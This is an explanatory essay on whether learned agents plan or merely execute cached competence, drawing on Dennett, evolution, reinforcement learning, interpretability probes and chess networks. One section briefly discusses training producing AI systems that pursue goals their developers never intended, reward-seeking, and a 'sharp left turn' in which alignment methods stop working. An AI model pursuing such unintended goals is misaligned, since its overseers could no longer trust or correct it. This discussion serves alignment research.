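# Competence without comprehension: whether learned agents plan, and how training can produce planning-like behaviour

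## What planning is and how competence can do without it

Planning means forming possible courses of action, evaluating their predicted consequences, and using the result to choose what to do. A person or machine can reach a distant goal through a long series of well-chosen steps without considering the future at all, because evolution, practice or neural network training can fit a system's responses to a problem in advance. The philosopher Daniel Dennett uses the phrase *competence without comprehension* for effective behaviour in a system that does not understand why the behaviour works. Whether an animal or a computer program plans depends on what happens inside it, and observing its success is often not enough to determine that.

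### Two ways out of a maze

Two robots stand at the entrance of a maze in which every wall joins the outer wall and the exit is a gap in the outer wall. One robot, the wall follower, keeps a feeler on the wall to its left as it walks. Gladkov and Pak (2025) describe the right-hand version of this rule as a deterministic way to explore a maze. The rule works because the wall beside the robot is one continuous surface from the entrance to the exit, however much it folds.

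The other robot, the map searcher, carries a map and works out its route before it moves. It writes 0 on the entrance square, 1 on each open square next to it, 2 on each unnumbered open square next to those, and so on until the exit has a number. Then it traces the numbers back down from the exit to the entrance, which gives a shortest route, and walks that route.

Both robots get out. To tell them apart, change the maze.

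If the exit moves to another part of the outer wall, the wall follower still finds it without any change to the robot. It starts out along the same route as before, because its turns don't depend on where the exit is. The map searcher may turn the other way at the first junction once the new exit is on its map.

A loop is a more serious problem for the wall follower. Suppose we remove some walls so that a small room stands free in the middle, with a corridor running all the way round it. We also close the gap in the outer wall and make the exit a staircase inside the room. The wall follower keeps its feeler on the outer wall, so it circles the corridor, passes the room's open door and returns to the entrance. It would repeat this circuit forever. The map searcher numbers its squares as usual and goes in through the door.

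A new wall across the corridor at one side of the room would join the room to the rest of the maze and remove the loop. The same left-hand rule would then lead the wall follower through the door. The map searcher, if its map is out of date, may follow a route that the new wall blocks. So planning does not guarantee better results, and the robots differ in which changes disrupt them.

A third robot, the arrow follower, makes the problem harder. An engineer has already worked out the shortest route to the exit from every square and painted an arrow on each floor tile, and the robot follows the arrows. From any starting square, its route is as short as the map searcher's, and no test in the unchanged maze can tell the two robots apart. If the exit is moved, the arrow follower still goes to the old one, because the engineer did the looking ahead and the robot only has the results.

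### What Dennett meant by comprehension

Natural selection shaped the parts of a bacterium, and there are sound engineering reasons for their structure. The bacterium benefits from these reasons, although neither it nor any part of it understands them. In *Resumen de From Bacteria to Bach and Back*, a summary of his 2017 book, Dennett (2018) calls such reasons "free-floating rationales" because no mind represents them until a biologist works them out. Comprehension, in this sense, means grasping the reasons. The wall follower lacks comprehension because it succeeds thanks to the continuity of the wall, and nothing in the robot represents that fact.

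In *Dennett's Canon and Major Cognitive Transitions*, the philosopher Hayley Clatterbuck (2018) describes the same contrast as one between acting in accordance with reasons and representing them. She identifies the rule Dennett draws from it, which is not to credit an animal with comprehension when competence alone can explain its behaviour. She argues that this rule, like every such rule in comparative psychology, relies on strong assumptions about what kinds of minds exist and how they evolved. Dennett (2018) replies in *Comment to Clatterbuck*, defending the absence of human-level comprehension as the null hypothesis and adding that comprehension is partial and variable even in people. That seems a reasonable starting point, but it is not evidence about any particular animal or machine, and it still has to be tested.

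A system can also plan without comprehending why its method works. The map searcher plans, yet it contains no account of why numbering squares outward from the entrance yields a shortest route. Dennett's scheme allows for this. His Popperian creatures, named after the philosopher Karl Popper, try out actions in an inner model before they act, and on his account they need not comprehend the model they use. Clatterbuck asks what selects among the options if the creature has had no feedback from acting and has no inner agent to judge them. Dennett suggests that in rudimentary cases each option arouses an immediate feeling, attractive or aversive, and the feelings rank the options. A robot can just compare two numbers. Planning requires some evaluation of options, but that evaluation can be entirely mechanical.

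### Policies, goals, plans and models

A *policy* is the rule, learned or built, that determines what a system does given what it observes. The wall follower's policy is to turn left if it can, otherwise go straight, otherwise turn right, and otherwise turn back. The map searcher also has a policy, but its policy includes a search. So we can't tell whether a system plans just from knowing that it has a policy.

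Here, a *goal* is an outcome that the system itself represents and can compare other outcomes with, such as reaching the exit marked on the map. A *plan* is a sequence of possible future actions. A *world model* is information in a system that predicts what follows from each action in each state. The map becomes a world model when the robot combines it with the rule that a step north leads to the next square north unless a wall is in the way.

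A *cached response* is one that earlier selection or learning has fitted to the situation, so the system can use it without predicting its consequences. The painted arrows are a pure case. They also show that a cached response can be as good as a planned one, as long as the world hasn't changed since the response was cached.

Reinforcement learning, the branch of AI in which programs learn from reward, has a similar contrast between model-based and model-free methods. In *model-based* learning, the program is given or learns an explicit world model and uses it. The game-playing program MuZero, for example, learns a model of its game and searches through it for good moves. In *model-free* learning, the program learns from reward with no explicit world model supplied or built in. It might still develop one during training, since "model-free" describes only what the designers put in.

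Decision-time planning happens when the system has to act, whereas background planning uses a world model during training to improve the policy. The resulting program may do no planning when it acts. The engineer with the paint did something very like background planning.

### Three requirements

An exact test of planning has to work for systems with no labelled map to inspect. Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, devised one in order to examine a network trained on Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes through a small warehouse. On their account an agent plans if it meets three conditions:

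1. It forms plans.
2. It evaluates those plans by predicting their consequences.
3. The plans influence what it does.

The arrow follower fails the first condition because it never holds more than the next step. A music box runs through a long fixed sequence but fails the second because it evaluates nothing. A chess computer would meet the first two conditions but fail the third if it displayed well-analysed lines of play on its screen while a separate routine picked its moves at random.

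The definition is close to older ones. Classical AI treated planning as a search for a sequence of actions that leads from the present state to a goal state, and one definition from neuroscience is selecting actions by the desirability of their outcomes. Reinforcement learning researchers usually also require an explicit world model. Bush and colleagues require only that the agent predict consequences by some means or other. Without this change, a model-free agent would fail by definition and there would be nothing to investigate. But "some means or other" is loose, and most of the difficulty in applying the test comes from the second condition.

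The three conditions also help to separate four things that discussions of planning often run together.

*Behaving as if for a goal* refers to outward behaviour. An observer can predict where the wall follower will end up by assuming it wants to get out, even though nothing inside it represents an exit.

*Representing a goal* takes more. Imagine a robot with a compass needle that always points to the exit. At every junction, the robot takes the corridor closest to the needle's direction. Its turns depend on where the exit is, but it doesn't look beyond the junction, so a dead end in that direction will trap it.

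A system can *predict the future* without having a goal, as a weather model does. It has *look-ahead* when it uses information about future states or moves to choose its present move. Look-ahead is still weaker than planning, because the system may not compare alternative courses of action.

*Planning* means using predictions to make such a comparison. An agent can plan carefully and still get poor results. For example, one that searches a badly wrong map for a route will blunder about, and nobody watching would think it had a goal.

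### Looking inside a network

Unlike the robots, a neural network has no program that a person can read. It consists of many simple units arranged in layers. Each unit takes in numbers from the layer before, multiplies each by a *weight*, adds up the products, and passes the sum through a simple function. The result is the unit's *activation*. The input, such as a maze coded as a grid of numbers, enters at the first layer, and the last layer produces a score for each possible move.

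The weights begin as random numbers, and *gradient descent* adjusts them. The training program measures the network's error on some examples, works out whether a small increase in each weight would raise or lower that error, and shifts every weight slightly in the direction that lowers it. It repeats this, often millions of times. When the training signal is reward, the adjustments make actions more likely if they led to more reward.

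This procedure does not specify how the network should solve the problem. In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of research on the internal workings of networks, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) write that people decide how models learn but not what they learn. Training on mazes could in principle produce a network that follows walls, uses stored directions, searches for a route, or does some mixture of these.

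One tool for finding out is the *probe*, a simple classifier trained to read a piece of information from a network's activations. Researchers run the trained network on many mazes, record the activations of one layer, and label each record with a fact such as whether the exit lies to the north. They train the probe on some of the records and test it on the rest. A linear probe, the most common kind, scores each possible answer by multiplying the activations by learned weights and adding up the results. The weights for each answer define a direction in the space of activations, and the further the activations lie along it, the higher the score.

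High accuracy shows that the information can be extracted from the network's activations, but the probe may have learned to compute the answer itself. *Probing Classifiers* (Belinkov, 2021) reports that probes recover a good deal even from networks with random weights. One check is a control task, in which the experimenters shuffle the labels so that a probe can succeed only by memorising. A probe's "selectivity" is the gap between its accuracy on the real task and on the control, and simple linear probes tend to be more selective than complex ones. As another check, Bush and colleagues trained comparison probes on the raw puzzle board. If a probe does far better with the activations than with the board, the network has probably computed part of the answer.

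Even a probe that passes these checks does not show that the network uses the information. Researchers train the probe after the network is finished, and the network's output never passes through it. Belinkov describes an experiment that trained networks on data in which some property of the sentences never varied, so it could not help with the task. Probes could still learn to read that property from the activations. A probe may also have learned to detect something that only correlates with the property. *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) cites a case in which highly accurate probes exploited the format of the task.

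To test for use, researchers turn to *interventions*, deliberate changes to the activations made to see whether the behaviour changes. There are several kinds.

- **Removal.** If *h* is the list of activations and *w* the probe's direction, the experimenter replaces *h* with *h* − (*h*·*w* / ‖*w*‖²)*w*, which deletes whatever lies along *w*, and checks whether performance drops.
- **Patching.** The experimenter copies activations from a run on one input into a run on another. If activations from a maze with a northern exit make the network head north in a maze with a southern one, they carry something that it uses.
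- **Addition.** The experimenter adds the probe's direction for a chosen answer to the activations and sees whether the network behaves as if that answer were true.

If deleting information from a network doesn't change its performance, the result is hard to interpret. Barez and colleagues point out that the network may hold the same information elsewhere or reach the same output by another path. A drop in performance can also mislead if the deletion removed other information.

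Probes and interventions can give opposite results about the same part of a network. In *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa*, Huang and Chang (2025) trained a twelve-layer image network to count black shapes on a grid, which it did without error. In the last layers, a probe could read the total from the activations at a single shape's position with more than 90% accuracy, but patching those activations left the network's answer unchanged. In the middle layers, probes read the total poorly, yet copying one shape's activations from a picture of two shapes into a picture of one changed the answer from 1 to 2. So a weak probe result does not show that a part of the network is unused. The experiment used one small network and artificial pictures, and Huang and Chang call their explanation of the mismatch preliminary, but one clear case is enough to show that a network does not necessarily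 use the information a probe can read from it.

The way researchers fit the probe matters too. *Pretty Linear Liars* (2026) found that probes fitted by ordinary least squares, the textbook method of drawing a best-fitting line, predicted the target well but failed when used for interventions. In a toy network, this happened even when the probe was fitted on every possible input. Probes with a penalty on large weights did much better when the experimenters set the size of the penalty by how well interventions worked.

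A probe might be able to read a network's next five moves from its activations even if the network never considered them. For example, the layout of a maze already fixes the next five moves of a wall follower. Bush and colleagues therefore use a different kind of evidence for each of their conditions for planning. They use probes to look for plans, and interventions to test whether those plans steer behaviour. To look for evaluation, they track the decoded plan while the network is still computing and check whether a route that leads nowhere gives way to a better one. The evidence for evaluation is the most open to interpretation, since a route can change before a decision without the network comparing it with another.

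## Selection without foresight in evolution and in neural-network training

The arrow follower's route was short because an engineer had searched the maze beforehand. A robot can also acquire a good route without anyone doing a search.

Suppose the way out of a maze passes twenty junctions, each offering a left or right turn, and every wrong turn leads to a dead end. A robot follows a list of twenty turns without sensing anything. A technician who has never seen the maze writes the first list by tossing a coin, then makes a copy with one randomly chosen turn reversed. If the copy gets the robot at least as far as the original did, the technician keeps the copy instead of the original. Otherwise, the technician keeps the original.

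Each copy has a one in twenty chance of reversing the turn at which the robot currently fails, so a correction takes about twenty copies. About ten of the original twenty turns are wrong, so the robot gets out after roughly 200 copies. Tossing coins for a new list each time would take about a million attempts, because only one list in 2²⁰ is right.

The random reversals provide variation, the comparison of distances provides selection, and keeping the better list provides retention. The procedure is fast because the technician gives credit for partial success. If the technician recorded only whether the robot got out, almost every list would score the same and the technician would have to guess. The final list fits the maze turn by turn, but neither the robot nor the technician could explain why the seventh turn is a left.

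In nature, reproduction rather than a technician determines which designs persist. *The Psychological Foundations of Culture* (Tooby and Cosmides, 1992), a founding text of evolutionary psychology, describes the process. Most mutations damage an organism's ability to reproduce, but a few improve it. A variant that leaves more offspring becomes more common and may replace its rivals, and later mutations then alter the improved design. Genes in one body mostly depend on that body's reproduction to be passed on, so selection favours parts that work together. Chance can spread useless variants, but it doesn't produce anything as intricate as an eye.

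Selection without foresight may also shape things that people make. Wasserman (2025), in *Decoupling Design from Darwinian and Skinnerian Selection*, cites Darwin's view that whoever first selected a pigeon with a slightly larger tail never imagined that its descendants would become fantails. He also describes a study of 470 violins. Over several centuries, the round sound holes of medieval fiddles gradually became the f-shaped holes of the classical violin, which give more acoustic power. The researchers suggested that copying errors produced the changes and that a preference for powerful instruments preserved them. Wasserman concludes that premeditation is the less likely explanation. But makers who deliberately lengthened the holes a little each time would have left the same gradual record, so the shapes alone don't show how much the makers understood.

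### Reasons that nobody represents

Dennett calls the reasons why evolved structures work "free-floating rationales". *Darwin's "Strange Inversion of Reasoning"* (Dennett, 2009) compares the food sieve of a caddisfly larva with a lobster trap. Both catch food from the water, and an engineer would explain their parts in much the same way. People who make lobster traps know most of the reasons for the design, pass them on and write them into patents. The reasons for the sieve's design are not represented in the larva's brain or in the process that favoured the sieve. Likewise, a cuckoo chick gets more food by pushing its host's eggs out of the nest, and it can do this without understanding the benefit.

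Philosophers disagree about what such reasons are. *Neo-Darwinists and Neo-Aristotelians* places Dennett among those who treat talk of purpose as useful shorthand for causal histories too long to spell out. On that reading too, the biologist can give the reason for the chick's behaviour without supposing the chick has it in mind.

Dennett takes the phrase "strange inversion" from an 1868 critic who found it absurd that, on Darwin's theory, a perfect machine could arise without anyone knowing how to make it. Dennett accepts the description and sees a second inversion in the work of the mathematician Alan Turing. Before electronic computers, "computer" was a job, and many of the people who did it had mathematics degrees. Turing showed that a machine could do their arithmetic without knowing what arithmetic is, by reacting at each step only to a symbol and its own current state. People who understood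 arithmetic still designed the computers, however, whereas Darwin's theory removed comprehension from the design process itself. Dennett thinks comprehension is built from parts that have none, and he doesn't conclude that machines can never comprehend. He thinks denying that they do becomes less convincing as their competence grows.

Experimenters can test how much an animal understands by changing its circumstances, much as we changed the maze. Dennett (1994), in *The Role of Language in Intelligence*, imagines a child who copies a weaverbird's nest blade by blade. The child and the bird would take the same steps, although the processes in their brains might have little in common. In his favourite real case, a researcher played recordings of running water to beavers, and they plastered the loudspeakers with mud. Covering the source of that sound usually helps a beaver maintain its dam,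 and a beaver seems able to build well with little more information than the sound.

### Where trying things out in the head begins

Dennett ranks creatures by how they test their options. *Darwinian creatures* have fixed responses, and natural selection does all the testing. *Skinnerian creatures*, named after the psychologist B. F. Skinner, try out actions and repeat the ones that bring rewards, so they can improve within a lifetime if an early mistake doesn't kill them. *Popperian creatures* reject some bad actions before performing them. *Gregorian creatures*, named after the psychologist Richard Gregory, also use tools that others have developed, above all words, and so benefit from tests they didn't carry out themselves.

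Popperian creatures are the first that can try out actions in their heads. Dennett argues that their inner model must contain a lot of information about the outside world, because otherwise it couldn't give them useful feedback on an action they haven't taken. The model doesn't have to be a replica, since imagining a hot stove can keep a creature from touching one even though nothing in its head gets hot.

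In *Towers and Trees in Cognitive Evolution*, the philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith (2018) accepts part of this ladder and adds a rung for animals that learn that one event predicts another, as Pavlov's dogs learned that a bell predicted food. On the evidence he reviews, every animal that can learn from the consequences of its actions can also learn in this simpler way, but some animals can learn only in the simpler way. He finds no fixed order above the Skinnerian creatures, because abstract concepts, causal reasoning and social learning may each develop without the others.

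Godfrey-Smith also thinks Dennett makes it too easy to be Popperian. Dennett has counted fish as Popperian because they use information from their surroundings to filter which new actions they try. Godfrey-Smith replies that Pavlovian learning would be enough to meet that standard. He requires something inside the animal that assesses the consequences of an action before the animal performs it. People meet this requirement, and some mammals and birds might. His version fits the definition of planning used here better, because a filter can block an action without predicting anything.

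Some cases fall in between, such as a rat that avoids the taste of a new food after a single illness following a meal of it. Dennett regards this as a crude substitute for a model of the world, though it resembles a quick update to one, because the rat relies on the association so mindlessly that experimenters can easily trick it. He describes all four of his creatures as caricatures and admits that he had said too little about how one kind could evolve into the next.

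### Executing adaptations

People plan, so natural selection has produced at least one planner. But that doesn't mean people plan for *fitness*, which is what natural selection favoured. Fitness is roughly an organism's success in passing on its genes through its own offspring and those of its relatives.

Tooby and Cosmides (1990), in *The Past Explains the Present*, argue that organisms are "adaptation-executers" rather than "fitness-maximizers". To explain why Susan salts her eggs, they ask what mechanism makes people like salt and how it suited the body's needs and the supply of salt in the Pleistocene, rather than how salting her eggs increases her fitness. They allow that some mechanisms pursue goals, such as staying warm or protecting an infant, but they are sure that none has maximum fitness as its goal. They trace the opposite view to a confusion between evolution and the individual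 animal. Feedback in evolution resembles an animal's goal-seeking, so people are tempted to attribute evolution's "goal" to the animal.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, illustrates the point with taste buds in *Adaptation-Executers, Not Fitness-Maximizers*. Fifty thousand years ago, a taste for sugar and fat led people to scarce calories, and those who had it left more descendants. Calories are now plentiful in rich countries, but the taste buds are the same, and ice cream stimulates them more strongly than any ancestral food did. Yudkowsky separates an adaptation's cause from its physical form and its present consequences. The cause of a taste bud is a long history of ancestors who ate well and reproduced. Its form is a molecular sensor connected to circuits that make a person want more of the same food, and its consequence today may be poor health. A person may also plan a trip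 across town for chocolate, which is real planning towards a goal that no longer serves fitness.

A defender of fitness-maximizing could object that an organism can both execute adaptations and maximize fitness. The chess computer Deep Blue worked by executing instructions, and it chose its moves because it was trying to reach strong positions. Perhaps organisms likewise maximize their *expected* fitness by executing adaptations, and go wrong when their surroundings mislead them.

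The two descriptions can both be true of one system, as the objection says. But Deep Blue scored possible positions and chose its moves by comparing the scores, so an engineer could identify the quantity it was maximizing. Nobody has found a comparable estimate of descendants in an animal. And if the claim about expected fitness covers even people who knowingly choose to have no children, no behaviour could count against it. Biologists can still use the claim to predict what animals will do in conditions like those in which they evolved, and Tooby and Cosmides accept it as a heuristic for that purpose.

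### From natural selection to gradient descent

Gradient descent also shapes a system by its results. If the *loss* *L* is the network's error as a single number, the adjustment to each weight *w* is

*w* ← *w* − *η* · ∂*L*/∂*w*

Here ∂*L*/∂*w* is the rate at which the loss rises as the weight increases, and *η* is a small number that sets the step size. Mutation is random, whereas this rule calculates which small change will reduce the loss before that change is made. But the rule uses only the slope at the current weights and includes no description of the finished network.

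The training program's rule uses the loss, but the network's calculation need not include it. The same is true of reward in much of reinforcement learning, where the program uses reward to adjust the weights, as the next section explains, and the network may never receive it as an input.

Alex Turner, an AI alignment researcher, argued in 2022 that reward is not the optimization target of the trained agent. Suppose a trainer rewards a robot for putting litter in a bin. Training strengthens whatever computations led to the reward, such as those that recognise litter and move the gripper, and these needn't include any thought about reward. Turner also points out that selection for reward is equally selection for anything that always accompanies it. If an agent gets reward only by reaching a goal, and the goal is the only red object in sight, then training favours an agent that seeks red objects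 just as much as one that seeks reward.

Turner's claim was limited to model-free methods that adjust a policy directly. The forum post *When is reward ever the optimization target* cites a counter-argument by the writer Gwern that reward is the target for a broad range of algorithms. MuZero supports Gwern's argument because it predicts rewards and searches for moves that lead to high ones. Language models raise a different difficulty because they learn about reward from text before they are trained with it, so reinforcement could strengthen reward-seeking thoughts that are already there. Partly for this reason, Turner now considers reward-seeking more likely than he did in 2022, though he still doesn't expect it to arise by default.

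Part of the disagreement is about what "target" means. *Two notions of a goal* distinguishes the states that an agent steers towards from the measure of success by which it learns. Once training stops, a network only chooses actions, so the measure has no further effect on it. The two are easy to confuse because people keep learning while they act. Turner's argument shows that a reward in training doesn't have to become a goal in the agent. Whether it has become one in a particular network has to be tested by experiment.

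### How far the comparison with evolution holds

Some writers on AI risk use human evolution to forecast what training will do. They argue that evolution selected for fitness but produced people who want other things, so training might produce AI systems with goals their developers never intended. Some also draw on the human leap from foraging to industry to predict a "sharp left turn", in which AI abilities suddenly grow much broader and the methods that kept the systems aligned stop working.

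*Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn* (Quintin Pope, 2023) argues that evolution and AI training are too different for one to be evidence about the other. Evolution adjusts a genome, which sets up a brain that then learns for itself. At two updates a second, a brain makes about 1.2 billion updates in the twenty years that evolution takes for one step. Pope says that in most species all this learning is lost at death. Human culture saves some of it, and even if only one part in ten thousand survives, culture advances about 100,000 times faster than genes. Pope attributes the human leap to the removal of this one bottleneck. AI developers put most of their computing power into a single large training run, so they have no comparable loss of learning to fix. He compares evolution to a car maker whose cars exploded because it used landmines as hubcaps, which is no reason to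 expect other makers' cars to explode.

Pope also denies that modern people are an ancestral system in a new environment. Each person learns from birth, so an ancient forager and a modern office worker result from two training runs on different data. On this view, the taste for sugar corresponds to the reward signal, not to the trained network. Evolution produced a reward signal that suited ancestral conditions, and a child who grows up with ice cream learns from it to like ice cream. *Two notions of a goal* gives this some support by observing that people are born with very few target states, such as suckling, and acquire the rest from feedback.

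Pope concludes that forecasters shouldn't cite evolution even as an illustration. *Response to Quintin Pope's Evolution Provides No Evidence* calls this "quite a leap", because the same standard would rule out most arguments from past cases. Pope also overstates the contrast between humans and other species. Other animals pass on some of what they learn, and Dennett mentions chimpanzee traditions of fishing for termites and cracking nuts. But this doesn't restore the forecast, which depends on AI development having a comparable bottleneck.

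Evolution is still a counterexample, as Turner uses it, to the idea that selecting for something must produce a system that pursues it. One counterexample is enough to refute that idea, however much evolution differs from training. But we can't infer from it how often training will produce a mismatch between what is selected for and what the system pursues, or how large the mismatch will be.

We also cannot infer from a process's lack of foresight whether its product plans. Human planning is itself an adaptation, and Tooby and Cosmides argue that even when people plan for a novel situation, they sort it into categories that past selection shaped. Dennett suggests that fixed routines do well in simple, regular surroundings, but that planning might be useful when conditions are harder to predict and more knowledge of the whole task helps. Just as evolution produced human planners, gradient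 descent might produce a learned optimizer, a network that itself searches for options that score well on an objective it represents.

Suppose the technician now moves the exit before every run. The random changes can also now alter the robot's sensors and circuits as well as its list of turns. A fixed list will soon fail. The technician still keeps whichever version gets further, and after enough copies the surviving robot may follow walls or search a map. The record of how far each version got might look the same either way.

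## How learning from reward stores the results of foresight

The technician who keeps the better of two lists judges each run as a whole. A reinforcement learning program can learn from every step of a run, even a step that brings no reward, by storing *values*, which are estimates of how much reward will follow from each place or move. A robot can then choose each move by comparing a few stored values.

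### Value spreads back from the reward

*Temporal-difference learning* is a standard way to learn values. Arthur Samuel's early checkers program used a method of this kind, and Sutton (1988), in *Learning to Predict by the Methods of Temporal Differences*, proved that such methods converge in certain special cases. After a step from place *s* to place *s*′, the program makes this update:

*V*(*s*) ← *V*(*s*) + *α*[*r* + *γV*(*s*′) − *V*(*s*)]

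*V*(*s*) is the value of the place the robot has just left, and *r* is the reward from that step. The discount *γ*, a number between 0 and 1, makes distant rewards count for less. The learning rate *α* sets how far the old value moves towards the new estimate. The part in square brackets is the *temporal-difference error*, which *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes as the gap between the old estimate and one improved by a single step of experience.

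Suppose a corridor leads through places A, B and C to food. Reaching the food brings a reward of 1, the discount is 0.9, and all values start at 0. The learning rate is 1, so the new value is *r* + 0.9 × *V*(*s*′).

| After run | *V*(A) | *V*(B) | *V*(C) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 2 | 0 | 0.9 | 1 |
| 3 | 0.81 | 0.9 | 1 |

On the first run, only the last step changes a value, because the earlier steps bring no reward and lead to places with a value of 0. On the second run, the robot steps from B into a place with a value of 1, so B's value becomes 0.9 × 1 = 0.9. On the third run, A's value becomes 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81. A planner at A that imagined the whole walk and discounted the reward for the delay would also calculate 0.81.

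The robot can use these values only if it knows where each move leads. *Q-learning*, a form of temporal-difference learning, removes that requirement by storing a value for each move in each place. If A also has a door to an empty cupboard, the robot finds 0.81 stored for going forward and 0 for the door, and goes forward. Nothing in the robot represents food at that moment. The stored value would still be 0.81 if the corridor ended at a battery charger that brought the same reward.

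Practical programs usually use a much smaller learning rate, so that one lucky or unlucky run doesn't overwrite everything learned before. Learning then takes more runs. With a learning rate of 0.1, the value of A after three runs would be only 0.00081.

Replay can replace some of these runs without moving the robot. After the first run, the program can replay the remembered step from B to C, which sets B to 0.9, and then the step from A to B, which sets A to 0.81. *Predictive representations can link model-based reinforcement learning to model-free mechanisms* (Russek, Momennejad and colleagues, 2017) describes this approach, called Dyna, in which the steps can come either from memory or from a learned world model. If they come from a model, the program is doing background planning.

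Given suitable learning rates and enough trials of every move, Q-learning converges on the values of the best possible policy. An agent with no world model can therefore learn the values that an ideal planner would calculate. In *Predictive representations*, Carvalho, Tomov and colleagues (2024) describe stored values as answers to a particular question about the future, kept in a form that is quick to use.

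A table of values would be far too large for chess, so a neural network calculates them instead. If *δ* is the temporal-difference error, the training program changes each weight *w* by

*w* ← *w* + *α* · *δ* · ∂*V*(*s*)/∂*w*

The reward affects the weights only through *δ*. When training ends, the program stops calculating *δ*, and the network just takes in a position and produces a number. Animals may learn in a related way. Russek and colleagues note that bursts of activity in dopamine neurons resemble temporal-difference errors, so researchers have long suggested that these neurons carry out temporal-difference learning.

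### Swapping the foods

Now suppose the corridor forks at A. The left branch passes through B and C to cheese, with a reward of 1, and the right branch passes through D and E to bread, with a reward of 0.5. After enough runs down both branches, the robot has stored 0.81 for turning left and 0.405 for turning right, so it turns left.

Overnight, someone swaps the foods. The robot turns left as usual and finds bread. The value of C falls to 0.5, but the value of turning left stays at 0.81, because the robot updated it when it left A, before it reached the bread. On the second run, the value of B falls to 0.45. On the third, the value of turning left falls to 0.405.

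That only produces a tie, because the value of turning right still reflects the bread that used to be there. If the robot breaks ties by tossing a coin, it needs three runs to the right before the cheese affects the value stored at the fork. On average, it settles on the correct branch nine runs after the swap.

A planner with a map and a list of foods needs no further runs to adjust if somebody tells it about the swap. It switches two entries in the list, calculates 0.81 for the right branch and 0.405 for the left, and turns right. If nobody told it, it would also go left at first.

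To compare the robots fairly, the experimenter carries each one to C and lets it take the last step to the food, then does the same at E. The robot with stored values now has 0.5 for C and 1 for E, but its values for the fork have not changed, so it turns left. The planner has corrected its list and turns right. Russek and colleagues stress that this is a difference in kind, not in learning speed. No learning rate would make the robot with stored values turn right, because it has not walked from the fork to the food since the swap. Devaluation experiments on animals use the same logic, making a food unattractive and then testing whether the animal still works for it.

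Carvalho and colleagues explain that a local change in the world usually requires only a local change in a world model. But many stored values may depend on the part that changed, and the agent has to relearn each one that does.

### The successor representation

Some agents can adapt to the swap without planning. The *successor representation*, which Peter Dayan introduced in 1993, stores where the agent tends to go instead of how much reward it tends to get. For each pair of places it holds

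*M*(*s*, *s*′) = the expected number of future visits to *s*′ after starting from *s*, with later visits discounted

A separate list holds the reward *R*(*s*′) at each place. The agent gets the value of a place by multiplying and adding:

*V*(*s*) = Σ *M*(*s*, *s*′) *R*(*s*′), summed over all places *s*′

At the fork, the robot can store one row of expected visits for each turn. The row for turning left has 1 for B, 0.9 for C and 0.81 for the left end. The row for turning right has 1 for D, 0.9 for E and 0.81 for the right end. With cheese on the left, turning left is worth 0.81 × 1 and turning right is worth 0.81 × 0.5.

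When the experimenter swaps the foods and carries the robot to each end, the robot corrects two entries in its reward list. Back at the fork, it calculates a value of 0.405 for left and 0.81 for right, and it turns right on the first attempt without having simulated the walk.

The experimenter now puts the foods back and rebuilds the corridors instead, so that C leads to the right end and E to the left end. The experimenter carries the robot to C and to E, and the robot learns where each now leads. But the rows for the fork haven't changed, so turning left still has an expected visit of 0.81 to the left end, where the cheese is. The robot turns left and arrives at the bread. It has to walk the new routes from the fork before those rows become correct.

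Russek and colleagues simulated both kinds of change in grid mazes. In one test, agents explored at random and then learned of a reward by being placed on it repeatedly. The agent with a successor representation could then take the shortest path from the start. An ordinary temporal-difference learner had learned nothing about the way there, even though it could look one step ahead. In the other test, a barrier closed the usual route, and the agents experienced it only from the neighbouring square. From the start, the agent with the successor representation still headed towards the barrier, whereas an agent with a full world model took the detour.

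The successor representation also fails to adapt to some changes in reward, because its expected visits depend on the policy the agent followed while learning them. If the robot has always walked past a side room off the left branch, its expected visits to that room are close to 0, so a large reward there would hardly affect its estimate of the value of turning left.

The successor representation lets an agent compare moves by where they lead, which is a form of look-ahead. But the agent doesn't form a sequence of actions, and its predictions come from earlier experience. Adapting at once when a reward moves is therefore not enough to show that an agent plans. Russek and colleagues point out that most of the evidence for model-based choice in animals and people comes from tasks that test this kind of adaptation. Closing a route is a stricter test, but an agent that has time to replay old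 steps after learning of the closure could correct its stored predictions before it has to choose.

The methods also differ in the resources they need. The table gives approximate figures for a maze of 100 squares, with four possible moves from each square and a fixed result for each move.

| Method | Numbers stored | Work at each choice | If a reward moves | If a route closes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
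| Stored values | 400 | Compare four numbers | Needs new runs | Needs new runs |
| Successor representation | 40,000 expected visits and 100 rewards | Multiply and add 100 pairs of numbers for each move | Adapts if its usual routes pass the new place | Needs new runs |
| World model with search | 400 results of moves and 100 rewards | Follow many possible routes step by step | Adapts once it has the news | Adapts once it has the news |

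The world model also needs the least experience in this maze, because one trial of each move is enough to record its result. Most of its computation happens when the robot has to choose a move. The amount of computation grows quickly in a game like chess, where each move multiplies the number of possible continuations.

### Learning from a planner's answers

A network can also acquire the results of foresight by copying a program that searches. Leela Chess Zero, a leading chess program, combines a neural network with a search and trains the network to match the search's output. It follows the method of DeepMind's AlphaZero program.

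The search is a form of *Monte Carlo tree search*, which builds a tree of possible continuations from the current position. It repeats three steps:

1. It follows moves down the tree until it reaches a position it has not examined. It favours moves that have led to good predicted results, moves that the network rates highly, and moves it has seldom tried.
2. It runs the network on the new position to get a predicted result for the game and a rating for each legal move.
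3. It goes back up the path, updating the average result of each move on it and adding one to each move's visit count.

Older versions estimated a position by playing random moves to the end of the game, hence the name "Monte Carlo". After many repetitions, most of the visits have gone to the moves with the best results, and the program plays the most visited move. This search meets all three of Bush and colleagues' conditions for planning.

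To produce training data, Leela plays against itself and records the visit counts for every position it meets. If *N*(*a*) is the number of visits to move *a*, the training target for that move is its share of the total:

*π*(*a*) = *N*(*a*) / Σ *N*(*b*), summed over all legal moves *b*

The network gives each move a probability *p*(*a*), and training reduces the *cross-entropy* −Σ *π*(*a*) log *p*(*a*), which is lowest when the network's probabilities equal the targets *π*(*a*). Suppose a knight sacrifice received 700 of 1,000 visits, a bishop move 200 and a pawn move 100. If the network gave the sacrifice a probability of 0.2, gradient descent would raise that probability toward the target of 0.7. A second output learns to predict the results of the games. The improved network then guides later searches, which supply better targets.

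After training, the network can choose a move in one *forward pass*, a single run of the calculation from input to output. The result approximates what the search would have found by examining many lines. In *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025) entered Leela's network on the chess site Lichess without its search. It earned ratings between 2,099 and 2,306 depending on the time limit, roughly the level of a strong club player.

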